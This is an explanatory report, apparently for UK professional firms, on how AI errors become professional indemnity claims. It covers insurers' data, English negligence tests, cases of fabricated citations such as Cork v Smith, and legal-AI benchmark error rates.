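| 2024 | 40 | 55% | 22 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 2026 | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Total | 170 | 34% | 58 |

At the end of 2026, the insurers would have seen about a third of the claims. If claims came in more slowly, with 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% arriving by the same points, the insurers would have seen about a fifth. An insurer could therefore estimate its eventual total better by multiplying its current AI claims by three or five.

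Delays in claims can make a large problem look moderate, but they are unlikely to hide it completely, and there are already fifty-eight claims. If AI errors were leading to claims at a high rate, some from 2023 and 2024 should have reached insurers by now, and Wooldridge and Maher would have had more to report. Either the rate is fairly low, the claims are unusually slow to arrive, or insurers have received them and nobody has connected them with AI. Delay is a more plausible explanation for engineers and architects, whose mistakes may not show until a building is in use, than for litigators, whose opponents often check their citations within weeks.

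During the pandemic, insurers and PI lawyers expected a surge in claims against solicitors, because staff were working from home with less supervision and a temporary cut in stamp duty had conveyancers rushing to complete. Tom Bedford, a partner at Clyde & Co, told Shahid in 2025 that the surge had not happened. Some claims arising from work in 2020 and 2021 may not yet have been made when he spoke, and AI differs from a lockdown in that firms will go on using it. But the episode is a good reason not to treat even a well-reasoned expert forecast of rising claims as if the claims already existed.

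### How an AI claim loses its label

Allianz's second argument is that insurers have already paid for AI losses without knowing it. According to Hinton's account of the November report, employees use public AI tools, or AI features built into ordinary software, without approval or a record, and most insurers aren't set up to track AI's part in a claim. Even when AI is known to be involved, the claim may fit an existing category just as well. A facial recognition tool that breaches people's privacy could count as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

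A PI claim can involve AI without the insurer's records showing it. For example, an accountant asks a chatbot whether a client qualifies for a tax relief, gets a wrong answer and puts it in a letter. Two years later the client receives a tax bill and complains. The client doesn't know about the chatbot, and the accountant may have forgotten it. If liability is clear, the insurer settles without asking how the mistake was made. It records the cause as "negligent tax advice", which is accurate but leaves out the chatbot.

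AI shows up more clearly in claims against company directors, partly because investors who accuse a company of "AI washing", or overstating what its AI can do, have to mention AI. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the US in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the Allianz release in LiveNews.co.nz. Allianz also cites the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Initiative, which counted 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. Neither set of figures shows that PI claims are growing at a similar rate. An AI incident can harm people without leading to a claim, and most incidents have nothing to do with professional advice.

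Allianz sorts AI losses into four categories by the part that AI played, so that the losses are recorded more consistently. Each category can include losses under different types of insurance, so PI claims can arise in all four, though more often in some than in others.

| Allianz's category | What it means | When it would be a PI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | The AI system is the main cause, through a wrong output, decision or action | A client loses money by relying on wrong AI-generated advice |
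| AI-related loss | AI matters, but the loss comes from wider legal, governance or business problems | A consultant misleads a client about what an AI product can do |
| AI-accelerated loss | Criminals use AI to make an attack or fraud more effective | A cloned voice persuades a solicitor to send away a client's money |
| AI-dependency loss | Something else goes wrong, and reliance on AI makes it last longer or cost more | An outage stops a firm's AI drafting system and it misses a client's deadline |

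Direct AI loss is the core of the PI risk and the closest match to "AI mistakes" in Everywhen's poll. But the category also includes claims that belong under other policies, such as Allianz's example of a crash victim who claimed that a truck's driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.

The other three categories fall under PI only when a client or another third party suffers the loss and holds the professional firm liable. The engineering firm Arup lost £20m in 2024 when fraudsters used a deepfake video call to trick an employee in Hong Kong. This was an AI-accelerated loss, but the money was Arup's, so PI insurance would not normally cover it. In an AI-dependency case that Allianz handled, an outage hit the platform on which a large retailer ran its AI forecasting and warehouse systems. Staff went back to paper and picked the wrong products. The loss was mainly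 the retailer's own business interruption, but it might have become a liability claim against a technology supplier if that supplier had caused the outage.

The boundary between the first two categories is not entirely clear. If the engineer in the earlier example copies a wrong AI result into a report without checking it, one claims handler might record a direct AI loss, while another might blame the firm's supervision and record an AI-related loss. Insurers will need a rule for such cases because they are likely to make up a large share of PI claims.

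### Hidden claims are not necessarily extra claims

In the November release, Michael Daum, who runs Allianz's centre for AI risk and claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz has claims files that outsiders don't, so his view deserves some weight. But Allianz also sells insurance, and it gives no estimate of how many AI claims go unrecorded.

A claim caused by AI counts towards an insurer's total even if nobody records AI as the cause. For example, if an insurer pays an accountant's client for wrong tax advice that came from AI, the payment still appears in its professional indemnity figures under tax advice. If AI were causing many additional mistakes, total claims should therefore be rising.

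Howden's *Solicitors' PII Market Report* (2026) describes notifications from solicitors as still elevated, and Wooldridge told Shahid that they had increased over the last three years, roughly the period in which firms adopted generative AI. Anyone who believes in hidden AI claims could fairly cite this increase as evidence.

There are good explanations for the increase other than AI. Bedford's 2025 list includes company failures, after which administrators look for someone to sue, and litigation funders with money to keep cases going. Higher property values also make mistakes more expensive. And the increase doesn't look much like one caused by AI. Conveyancing notifications have fallen while probate notifications have risen, and there is no obvious reason why AI would do more harm to wills than to house sales.

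Falling premiums are not conclusive evidence about AI risk either. Lockton found that the cost of law firms' primary layer of cover fell by an average of 11% as a share of fee income in 2025/26, Shahid reports. Insurers who expected many AI claims might be slower to cut prices. But new insurers have been competing for business, and an insurer may accept a risk it can't measure rather than lose the client. In Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity (PI)*, the UK head of PI at the insurer RSA warns that insurers are carrying exposure to generative AI that they have not priced, and that claims seem inevitable.

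AI may also prevent claims. Suppose a firm's lawyers overlook ten important clauses a year, then start using an AI tool that catches six of these but misreads three others. The firm now makes seven errors a year instead of ten, and three of the seven are AI mistakes. Its insurer could truthfully report that AI is behind nearly half of the firm's errors, even though the tool has reduced the total. The Lloyd's Market Association asked only about losses and acknowledged that the benefits it had left out could be material. A firm deciding whether to use the tool needs to know whether AI increases claims, which a count of claims involving AI doesn't show.

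### The data that would settle it

Insurers already have most of the information needed to tell whether AI losses are hidden or simply not occurring, or could start collecting it at modest cost.

- They could record AI's part in every new claim. The form would ask whether anyone used AI on the disputed work, which tool, who checked the output, and whether the error came from the AI or from something else. "Don't know" has to be one of the answers, because a blank box looks the same as "no AI involved".
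- They could reopen old files. An insurer might take a random sample of 500 closed claims about work done since 2023 and ask the firms for drafts and software logs. If none of the 500 involved an AI error, and the records were good enough to show one, the true share would very probably be below 0.6%. (The chance of finding none in 500 when the share is 0.6% is 0.994 to the power of 500, or about 5%.) If 50 did, Allianz would be right about the hidden claims, and by a wide margin.
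- They need to know how much work involves AI. Imagine that 30 of 100 claims come from AI-assisted jobs. This looks alarming until it turns out that firms used AI on 5,000 of their 10,000 jobs. The claim rate is then 0.6% with AI and 1.4% without it. The jobs have to be similar for this to mean much, since firms may give AI the easy ones.
- To separate late claims from absent ones, they could group claims by the year of the work and compare them at the same age. Two years on, has work from 2024 produced more claims than work from 2018 had after two years? If it hasn't, and the same is true after four years, delay becomes a much weaker explanation.

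Some of this has begun. Hinton reports that Allianz is building a system to track AI claims by cause across all its lines of business, and that the risk-modelling company CyberCube has matched types of AI event to types of policy. The Lloyd's Market Association has suggested detailed case studies that apply a specific policy wording to a specific event. A partner or broker can help by asking the firm's insurer at renewal whether its claims records have a field for AI. Without one, the insurer may say it has seen no AI claims when it has just not identified them.

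## How an AI error becomes a claim against a professional

A client may have no claim against a firm even when nobody disputes that the firm's AI tool made a mistake. Under the English law of negligence, the client has to show that the professional owed a duty of care, that the work fell below the standard of reasonable skill and care, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. England has no general liability law for AI, so the same tests apply to AI errors as to other professional errors.

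### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement

Few AI cases have reached the English courts. The fullest guide to how judges are likely to decide them is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published in final form on 7 July 2026. The taskforce works to clarify how English law applies to new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports it, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

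Lavy, Munden and colleagues, who drafted the statement, call it authoritative in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, but it doesn't bind any court. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *FutureProof* (2026) that the taskforce warns readers not to rely on the statement in particular circumstances. It may still carry a lot of weight, because English judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

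The taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with most AI disputes. It treats AI as a tool that a professional must choose and use with reasonable skill and care. It says that putting a client's confidential papers into an insecure AI system is "highly likely" to be a breach of duty. A professional who doesn't oversee a system's output is "likely" to be negligent, and so is one who uses a new or untested product on client work without looking into it properly. Failing to tell the client about the use of AI only "may" be a breach.

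A client can recover little for a breach unless it caused a loss. If an accountant uses a chatbot without telling the client and the advice is correct, the client may be annoyed but will usually have nothing to claim.

### An invented claim about a tax relief

Suppose that in December 2024 a sales director bought 10% of the trading company she works for. In spring 2026 a buyer offers a price for her shares that would give her a £1m gain. She asks her accountant whether she would get business asset disposal relief, which cuts capital gains tax from 24% to 18% on up to £1m of gains in a lifetime. To qualify, she must have worked for the company and owned at least 5% of it for two years.

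The accountant asks an AI tool. It gives the minimum period as one year, which was the rule until April 2019. The accountant copies this into a letter, and the client sells in June 2026, after 18 months. In 2028 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) refuses the relief. The client's tax comes to £240,000 instead of £180,000, and a second accountant charges her £3,000 to sort out the return. She would have qualified if she had sold in December 2026.

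The duty of care is easy to establish. The accountant agreed to advise this client on this question, so both the contract and the law of negligence require reasonable skill and care. Using AI doesn't change this. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty whether or not software helps read the scan.

Duty would be harder to show if someone other than the client brought the claim. Suppose the client shows the letter to a colleague, who relies on it and sells his own shares. The colleague's claim would probably fail, because the accountant never agreed to advise him and may not know he exists. The client might also have difficulty showing a duty if the firm had agreed only to prepare the company's annual accounts and she had asked about her own tax in passing.

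To prove breach, she must show more than a wrong answer, because accountants don't normally guarantee that they will be right. The court asks whether the accountant acted as a reasonable body of the profession would have done. HMRC's published guidance gives the two-year rule and takes a few minutes to read, so an expert witness willing to defend this letter would be hard to find. The breach is the failure to check the rule, whether the one-year figure came from AI or an old textbook.

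The accountant would have a much better defence if the law had been unclear and competent tax advisers had disagreed about it, or if the accountant had checked a reputable, up-to-date tax manual that contained the same mistake. Showing that rival firms also send out AI answers unchecked might not help. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), warns that following common practice may not be enough if the practice is careless.

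### What would the client have done?

Causation is likely to be the hardest part of this claim to prove. Under the usual "but for" test, the client must show that she would not have suffered the loss without the breach. She has to persuade the court that, if the right advice had told her that selling in June would cost her £60,000 in tax, she would have waited until December. If she needed the money in June to buy a house, the court may decide that she would have sold anyway.

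Waiting would also have required the buyer's agreement. English courts treat this question differently because it depends on someone else's decision. The client needs to show only a real and substantial chance that the buyer would have agreed, and the court then awards a matching share of the loss, such as 40% for a 40% chance.

A tax bill isn't automatically a loss either. If she had owned only 3% of the company, she would not have qualified in December either, and she would have owed the £240,000 anyway. She might still recover the second accountant's fee, or show that she would have refused to sell at that price, but she couldn't claim the value of a relief that was never available to her.

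The court can also reduce her damages to reflect her own share of the blame, which lawyers call contributory negligence. This could apply if the accountant had asked her to check a summary that gave the correct two-year rule and she ignored it.

| What the evidence shows | Damages for the extra tax |
|---|---|
| She would have waited, and the buyer would certainly have agreed | £60,000 |
| The same, but she was 25% to blame | £45,000 |
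| She would have waited, with a 40% chance that the buyer would agree | £24,000 |
| She would have sold in June anyway | Nothing |
| She owned only 3%, and would still have sold at that price | Nothing |

The firm's engagement letter might limit these sums further, provided that the limit is fair.

Nobody has to explain why the AI tool produced the old rule. In a typical claim about professional advice, the hard question is what the client and the buyer would have done, and how the AI model works has no bearing on that. The taskforce does expect the opacity of AI systems to make causation difficult in some disputes, and A&O Shearman describe several ways round this. Experts could rerun the system with different inputs. A court could also take a more generous view of the client's evidence if the firm had failed to keep records that would have settled the point. In exceptional cases, judges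 have relaxed the "but for" test. In *Fairchild*, where science could not identify which exposure to asbestos had caused a cancer, it was enough that the defendant had materially increased the risk.

The prompts and drafts still matter as evidence of breach. A log showing that the accountant opened HMRC's guidance before writing the letter would help the defence. If the log shows a warning to verify the answer, followed two minutes later by the letter, the firm will probably want to settle.

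### Why the firm answers for the tool

The client can't sue the AI tool, because it isn't a legal person. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for the tool for the same reason. Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for a wrong committed by another person, usually an employee. The accounting firm is liable here because its accountant sent a careless letter, and because the firm itself promised the client reasonable skill and care.

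Some duties make it even harder to blame a supplier. The taskforce says an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step to keep the patient safe. Lawyers call such a duty non-delegable. Simmons & Simmons suggest that courts may treat a designer's duty to know and apply published construction standards in the same way. An engineer whose software relied on a superseded standard could not then escape liability by pointing out that the software was usually reliable.

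A firm may also be liable for answers that no employee has seen. If the accountants put a chatbot on their website and present it as speaking for them, a court is likely to treat its statements as the firm's own. No English authority directly addresses this point, but Legal Futures mentions a Canadian case in which an airline was liable for its chatbot's false statements. A clear notice that the answers come from AI and that nobody has reviewed them would make liability less likely, though it would help much less in a signed letter of advice.

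The client might also try suing the supplier, particularly if the accounting firm were uninsured. She has no contract with the supplier, so she would need to show that it owed her a duty of care. The taskforce thinks the maker of a narrowly targeted application could owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for professionals to spot and capable of causing harm. A tool sold to answer accountants' tax questions might count as narrowly targeted, but an error that anyone could find on HMRC's website does not sound hard to spot. A claim against the company behind a general-purpose model would be even less promising, because people can use the model for almost anything.

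Product liability law doesn't fill the gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make a producer liable without proof of fault, but the taskforce thinks it generally excludes pure software. The Law Commission plans to review that exclusion. Even if the Act did cover software, it would not help someone who had paid too much tax, because it deals with death, injury and damage to private property.

### What the firm can recover from the supplier

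Once the firm has compensated its client, it may want the supplier to share the cost. Its best claim is normally under their contract, but software contracts tend to favour the supplier. Many limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Suppliers also often use them to warn that the output may be wrong and to require the customer to check it.

Suppose the accounting firm pays £6,000 a year for its tax tool and has to pay the client £63,000, including the second accountant's fee. If the supplier's liability is limited to 12 months' fees, the firm could recover at most £6,000 and would bear the other £57,000. If the accountant had used a £20-a-month chatbot on similar terms, the maximum would be £240. The firm may not recover even these amounts, because it first has to show that the supplier broke a promise. A supplier that promised regular updates to its tax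 rules may have broken that promise by leaving in a rule that changed in 2019, but one that promised only access to a chatbot probably has not broken any.

The firm could challenge the limit under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which lets courts strike out unreasonable terms in a supplier's standard contract. A professional firm that knew about the limit and could have chosen another product would not have a strong case. The Act also may not apply if foreign law governs the contract.

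The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 offers another route, by letting someone who is liable for a loss recover a share from anyone else liable to the same victim for the same damage. The taskforce suggests that an NHS trust could use it against the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. To use it, the accountants would have to show that the supplier was liable to their client, which again raises the difficult argument about duty.

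A&O Shearman call companies that build applications on other firms' models a "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to their customers without being able to pass the loss back to the model's developer. A professional firm can end up in much the same position, with less bargaining power. If its PI insurer pays the claim, the insurer can normally take over the firm's rights against the supplier, but subject to the same limit.

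A firm therefore needs to read the liability clause before it buys the tool. A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher limit, while a small one could at least look for a supplier that promises to keep its legal or tax content up to date and to retain logs long enough to be useful in a claim several years later.

### Costs orders and payments to clients

The best-known AI cases against professionals so far have led to public criticism, costs orders and referrals to regulators. A firm estimating its exposure to client claims should count these separately from damages.

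| Consequence | Who decides | Who receives any money | Does the client need to have lost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted costs order | The court | Usually the opponent | No |
| Discipline | The regulator or a disciplinary tribunal | Not the client | No |
| Refund or reduced fee | The firm and client, usually by agreement | The client | No |
| Damages | The court, or the parties if they settle | The client | Yes |

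Whether professional indemnity insurance covers costs orders and fines depends on the policy. A wasted costs order makes lawyers personally pay costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct.

In the High Court case *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), lawyers for a homeless man challenging the council cited five cases that did not exist. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The use of AI was suspected but not proved, although people often describe Ayinde as an AI case. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, wrote that there was no accepted explanation of where the cases had come from.

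There is no such doubt about the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), usually known as Cork v Smith. The law firm Pinsent Masons had made a routine application to transfer a group of insolvency appointments from one practitioner to another. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to release the outgoing liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting, and the program made up the text of a rule that would have answered the question perfectly.

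The program's replies repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but the junior solicitor apparently didn't do so. A senior associate and a partner approved the letter to the court without checking the rule or knowing that AI had been involved. Judge Mullen looked up the rule, found that it dealt with something else, and asked for an explanation.

The junior solicitor used AI again to draft the reply, which said that the invented rule was only a summary of several real ones. The judge could not accept this and ordered witness statements. The firm then produced 59 pages of the AI conversation, and the senior associate and the partner gave accounts that the judge considered frank.

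Pinsent Masons agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of hiring new solicitors. This is the closest of the English cases to a client claim, and the four tests show why it was a small one. The firm clearly owed its clients a duty, and sending the letter unchecked looks like a breach of it. But the clients got essentially the order they wanted, with some delay, so their loss was limited to legal costs.

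The second letter probably did the firm more harm than the first. Judge Mullen wrote that if the firm had given the true explanation and apologised, no further action might have been needed beyond paying the clients' costs of the first letter. A firm that finds an AI error should establish what happened before explaining it to anyone, and should not leave the explanation to the person who made the mistake.

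### Discipline and the SRA's warning

Pinsent Masons also referred itself to the SRA. Judge Mullen publicly admonished the firm and the two senior lawyers, and left the regulator to investigate all three people involved. He considered contempt proceedings over the junior solicitor's conduct but decided they would be disproportionate. He made no final findings of fact, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses and the junior solicitor had not given evidence.

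His approach came from the High Court's decision in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which followed a later hearing about the lawyers in Ayinde and one other case. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on a colleague's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources. The barrister in Ayinde had met the threshold for contempt proceedings (Kingsley Napley, 2026), but the court chose not to start them and referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

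In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used public AI tools, according to Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI*. The court referred that solicitor to the SRA too. Clients of every profession now bring AI-generated analysis to their advisers, and an adviser who adopts it becomes responsible for it.

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) dealt with two immigration cases, and its main issue was supervision. In one case, an adviser had cited a non-existent decision, Horleston. He first denied using AI, but later thought he might have clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident. When the tribunal tried Google's AI, it named judges who had supposedly decided Horleston, then gave different names when the tribunal reworded its question. The adviser had also put clients' Home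 Office letters into ChatGPT, which the tribunal considered a breach of confidentiality. The tribunal did not refer him to his regulators because he had already reported himself.

In the other case, a solicitor had let his brother, whom he described as a very junior caseworker, draft the grounds for a judicial review. They contained four false or badly wrong citations, one of which misdescribed a decision by the judge who was reading the papers. The solicitor told the tribunal that his staff had no means of using AI at work, although they all had access to Google. The tribunal referred him to the SRA. The judges said it didn't matter whether the errors came from ChatGPT or from a "hapless trainee". They added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work.

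By the summer of 2026 the SRA had seen enough of these cases to issue a warning. *Misuse of AI* (2026), published on 17 August, covers false information in court papers and other documents, and the loss of client confidentiality. It relies on existing rules, under which solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it, supervisors answer for the people they manage, and firms must have effective systems for controlling risk. A firm that disregards the notice risks disciplinary action.

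The notice could also matter in negligence claims. The taskforce expects courts to consider professional guidance when they decide what a competent practitioner would have done, although a breach of a regulator's rules doesn't in itself prove negligence. The senior associate in Cork v Smith said she had not known about AI hallucinations at the time. The same explanation from a solicitor would carry little weight for work done after August 2026.

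The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. They concern inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality, and some investigations are continuing. The reports are allegations, and some may not be upheld. Their number is also a poor guide to how often AI causes clients to lose money, since a solicitor can cite a fake case without harming the client, and a bad contract clause that loses a client a large sum may go unreported.

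In *AI in practice*, Menzies (2026), a director of the Scottish accountants' body ICAS, called Cork v Smith a clear warning for professionals.

### The Deloitte refund

In the best-known example outside law, Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report in 2025 for the government's employment department about an automated system that penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. An academic noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist, and it also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed in it that a generative AI model had been used, and in October agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

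The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, which explains why the affair ended in a partial refund. The government had paid for careful work and received something less, so it had an obvious complaint about the fee. To claim damages for a larger loss, it would have needed to show that it had acted on something false in the report and was worse off as a result. If the invented research had supported a recommendation that cost the government A$20m, Deloitte could have faced a claim for far more than the refund.

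For most firms, a refund is more likely than a court case. A client who spots a fake reference before relying on the work may refuse to pay. These disputes rarely become public unless the client is a government.

### Has any client won damages?

No reported English judgment appears to have awarded a client damages because a professional relied on a wrong AI answer, and no settlement of such a claim in England appears to have been made public. This fits the scarcity of AI claims in insurers' data, but it is limited evidence that such claims are rare, because most professional negligence claims settle, usually in private.

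Some reports of US cases can make a court sanction look like a negligence claim. In June 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals sanctioned a lawyer who had cited cases invented by AI in a medical malpractice appeal. He must pay "actual damages and expenses", in an amount the trial court will decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). The court was penalising him for how he had conducted the case, and his client had not sued him for negligence.

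The public cases are also a misleading guide to which errors will produce claims. Judges look up citations, so they find fake ones quickly and write about them in published judgments. Nobody routinely checks an accountant's letter or a surveyor's report that way. Cécile Perrault, a tax disputes solicitor at Stewarts, expects negligence claims to come from subtler mistakes, such as a contract clause that looks sound but weakens the client's position, or a summary that leaves out an important qualification. Perrault also warns that AI can repeat one error across many matters. If the accountant in the invented case had saved the letter as a template and sent it to 12 clients, each might have a claim.

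Perrault's argument is persuasive because it follows from the tests for negligence, which require the client to have suffered a loss. A fake case in a court document embarrasses the lawyer and wastes time, but the client may still win on the real law. A summary that omits a qualification can lead the client to sign a bad deal and lose money on it.

### Could a firm be negligent for not using AI?

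A firm can't remove the risk completely by banning AI. Niya Phiri, a partner at Clyde & Co, told Shahid that AI will reach a "tipping point" where it becomes part of deciding whether a solicitor has met the necessary standard. Phiri said many firms expect that not using AI, or not using it enough, will eventually become a claims issue. DAC Beachcroft note that Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, gave a speech in March 2024 predicting claims for negligent failure to use AI.

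The taskforce agrees that such claims are possible and gives three examples. A radiologist might fail to use an affordable AI system that is highly effective at finding tumours. An auditor might not use AI to look for fraud and anomalies in a very large number of similar transactions. A solicitor in a major commercial case might fail to suggest to the client an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a mass of documents, though the solicitor would not necessarily have to use AI.

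A&O Shearman are more cautious. They argue that if several tools are suitable for a task, the choice should normally be left to the professional's judgement. They read the radiologist example as suggesting that liability would arise only if the choice could make a major difference to the outcome, though they accept that some of the taskforce's other examples involve smaller differences.

A client who blames a professional for not using AI would also have a lot to prove. Suppose an accountant works through a client's records by hand and misses a tax relief worth £30,000. The client would need expert evidence that competent accountants were using AI tools for that kind of work at the time, and would have to show that the tool would probably have found the relief. It would often be simpler to argue that a competent accountant should have found it without AI.

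The court applies the standard that prevailed when the professional did the work. An accountant who did the job by hand in 2026 should not be liable in 2030 just because every firm has an excellent tool by then. But a firm that still works by hand in 2030 may find the practice hard to defend, even though it was respectable in 2026.

For now, most firms face a much greater risk from relying on AI without checking it than from not using it. The Ayinde and Cork judgments and the SRA's notice all condemn unchecked work, while the argument that not using AI could lead to a claim still rests on predictions and hypothetical examples. That argument is strongest where there is too much material for people to read properly, as in a large audit or a lawsuit with a million documents. A firm that does this kind of work should keep a note of why it did or didn't use AI on a job. A sole practitioner who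 answers a tax question by reading HMRC's guidance faces little risk from not using AI.

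## How often AI work is wrong and how much review catches

A firm can estimate what AI errors might cost by multiplying five numbers:

annual cost = AI-assisted documents × share with a material error × share of those errors that review misses × share of missed errors that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

A material error is one that could change what the client does, pays or receives.

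Suppose a firm sends out 5,000 AI-assisted documents a year and 2% of the drafts, or 100, contain a material error. If reviewers catch 90% of these faulty drafts, 10 reach clients. If 5% of those lead to a claim, at an average cost of £80,000, the firm can expect half a claim from each year's work, or £40,000. If reviewers catch only 70%, three times as many faulty drafts reach clients (30), and the expected cost triples to £120,000.

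These are long-run averages. If claims arise independently, an average of half a claim means about a 61% chance of no claim from a given year's work, a 30% chance of one, and a 9% chance of two or more. One error repeated across many clients would make the bad years worse. The insurer would pay most of the £40,000. With the £10,000 excess from the earlier lease example, the firm's share would average £5,000 a year, excluding defence costs.

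In the same rough calculation, raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% saves £80,000 in expected claims, or £16 a document, enough to pay for only a few minutes of a qualified person's time. The true value is higher because the £16 leaves out disciplinary action, lost clients and wasted fees. The firm would do better to spend an hour on a £5m contract and very little on a routine covering letter than to give every document the same quick check.

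### The same sum without AI

The £40,000 doesn't show that AI has made the firm riskier, because people make mistakes too. Suppose the same firm used to write its 5,000 documents without AI, with material errors in 3% of drafts, and reviewers caught 85% of those errors.

| | AI, 90% caught | AI, 70% caught | No AI, 85% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Errors that reach clients | 10 | 30 | 22.5 |
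| Expected claims | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Expected cost | £40,000 | £120,000 | £90,000 |

With these invented figures, AI saves the firm £50,000 a year if reviewers catch 90% of its errors and costs an extra £30,000 if they catch 70%. It breaks even at 77.5%. AI can therefore make fewer errors than people and still lead to more claims if its errors are harder to spot. If the firm produces more documents with AI, it should compare the cost per document.

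There is some evidence that unassisted lawyers do no better than AI. *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* describes a test in which three legal AI products, ChatGPT and lawyers working without AI answered research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of each other and equalled or beat the lawyers. But Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’* notes that key suppliers did not take part. The test also compared AI alone with lawyers alone, whereas at most firms lawyers review AI drafts.

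*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several experiments, including one with consultants at Boston Consulting Group that came closer to that arrangement. Consultants with AI did better than unassisted colleagues on tasks that suited the model, but worse on a task the researchers had chosen because it didn't. The model is now old, but a firm should still expect results to vary by type of work and do the calculation separately for each.

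### Error rates in legal work

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and listed what a correct answer to each must contain. The models could search the web and a database of cases. An answer passed only if it included everything on the list and its citations were genuine. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the marks with partial credit.

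Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the test's public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.77%. The scores appear to be based on the 208 questions held out for testing, which would put Gemini one question ahead of the three models tied for second. The area of law made much more difference than the choice among these top models. The best score was 80% in health law and 45.5% in family law, though these areas had only 30 and 22 questions.

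Invented citations caused few of the failures. Only 4.3% of the answers in the original study had the right content but failed because of a citation. The 13 models failed on about 73% of questions on average, so citations alone account for roughly 6% of the failures. In most of the rest, the answer left out or misstated something the attorneys considered essential, such as a controlling case. A firm that checks only whether the cases exist would miss nearly all of these.

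Longer documents are harder to get completely right. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* covers 120 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, such as reviewing a set of contracts and writing a report for a deal team. The top-scoring model, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, released in November 2026, met 94.4% of the individual requirements but met every requirement on only 20.8% of the tasks. Small failure rates add up. If a report had 27 requirements and a model independently met each one 94.4% of the time, it would meet all 27 only about 21% of the time.

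Artificial Analysis also counted material hallucinations, meaning false statements that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 per task, or about one in every 33 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, averaged 0.75 at its highest effort setting. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, from September, met more of the requirements than either (96.0%) but averaged 1.68 hallucinations, so its reports would often look the most complete of the three while containing the most false statements.

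Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weaknesses were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. That may be a fair impression of general use, but three material hallucinations in every four legal tasks is far too many for a firm to stop checking.

A model's ranking depends on how the tester sets up the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's version of the Harvey tasks, with 15.0%. On Vals AI's version, the *HLAB-Vals-1.1 leaderboard*, it came twelfth with 16.25%, and Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08%. A firm choosing a tool should use these tables to make a shortlist, then try the shortlisted tools on its own work.

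### Consulting and research

*APEX-Agents* (January 2026) tested AI on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, with the files and software a person would use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best first-attempt score in management consulting, 22.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best in corporate law, 25.9%. Both models date from late 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are more useful as a baseline than as an estimate of current errors.

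The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any of the tasks. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released that month and top Epoch's index of general ability. The work was research rather than client advice, but much of it would be familiar to a consultant, including analysing data and deciding which findings matter.

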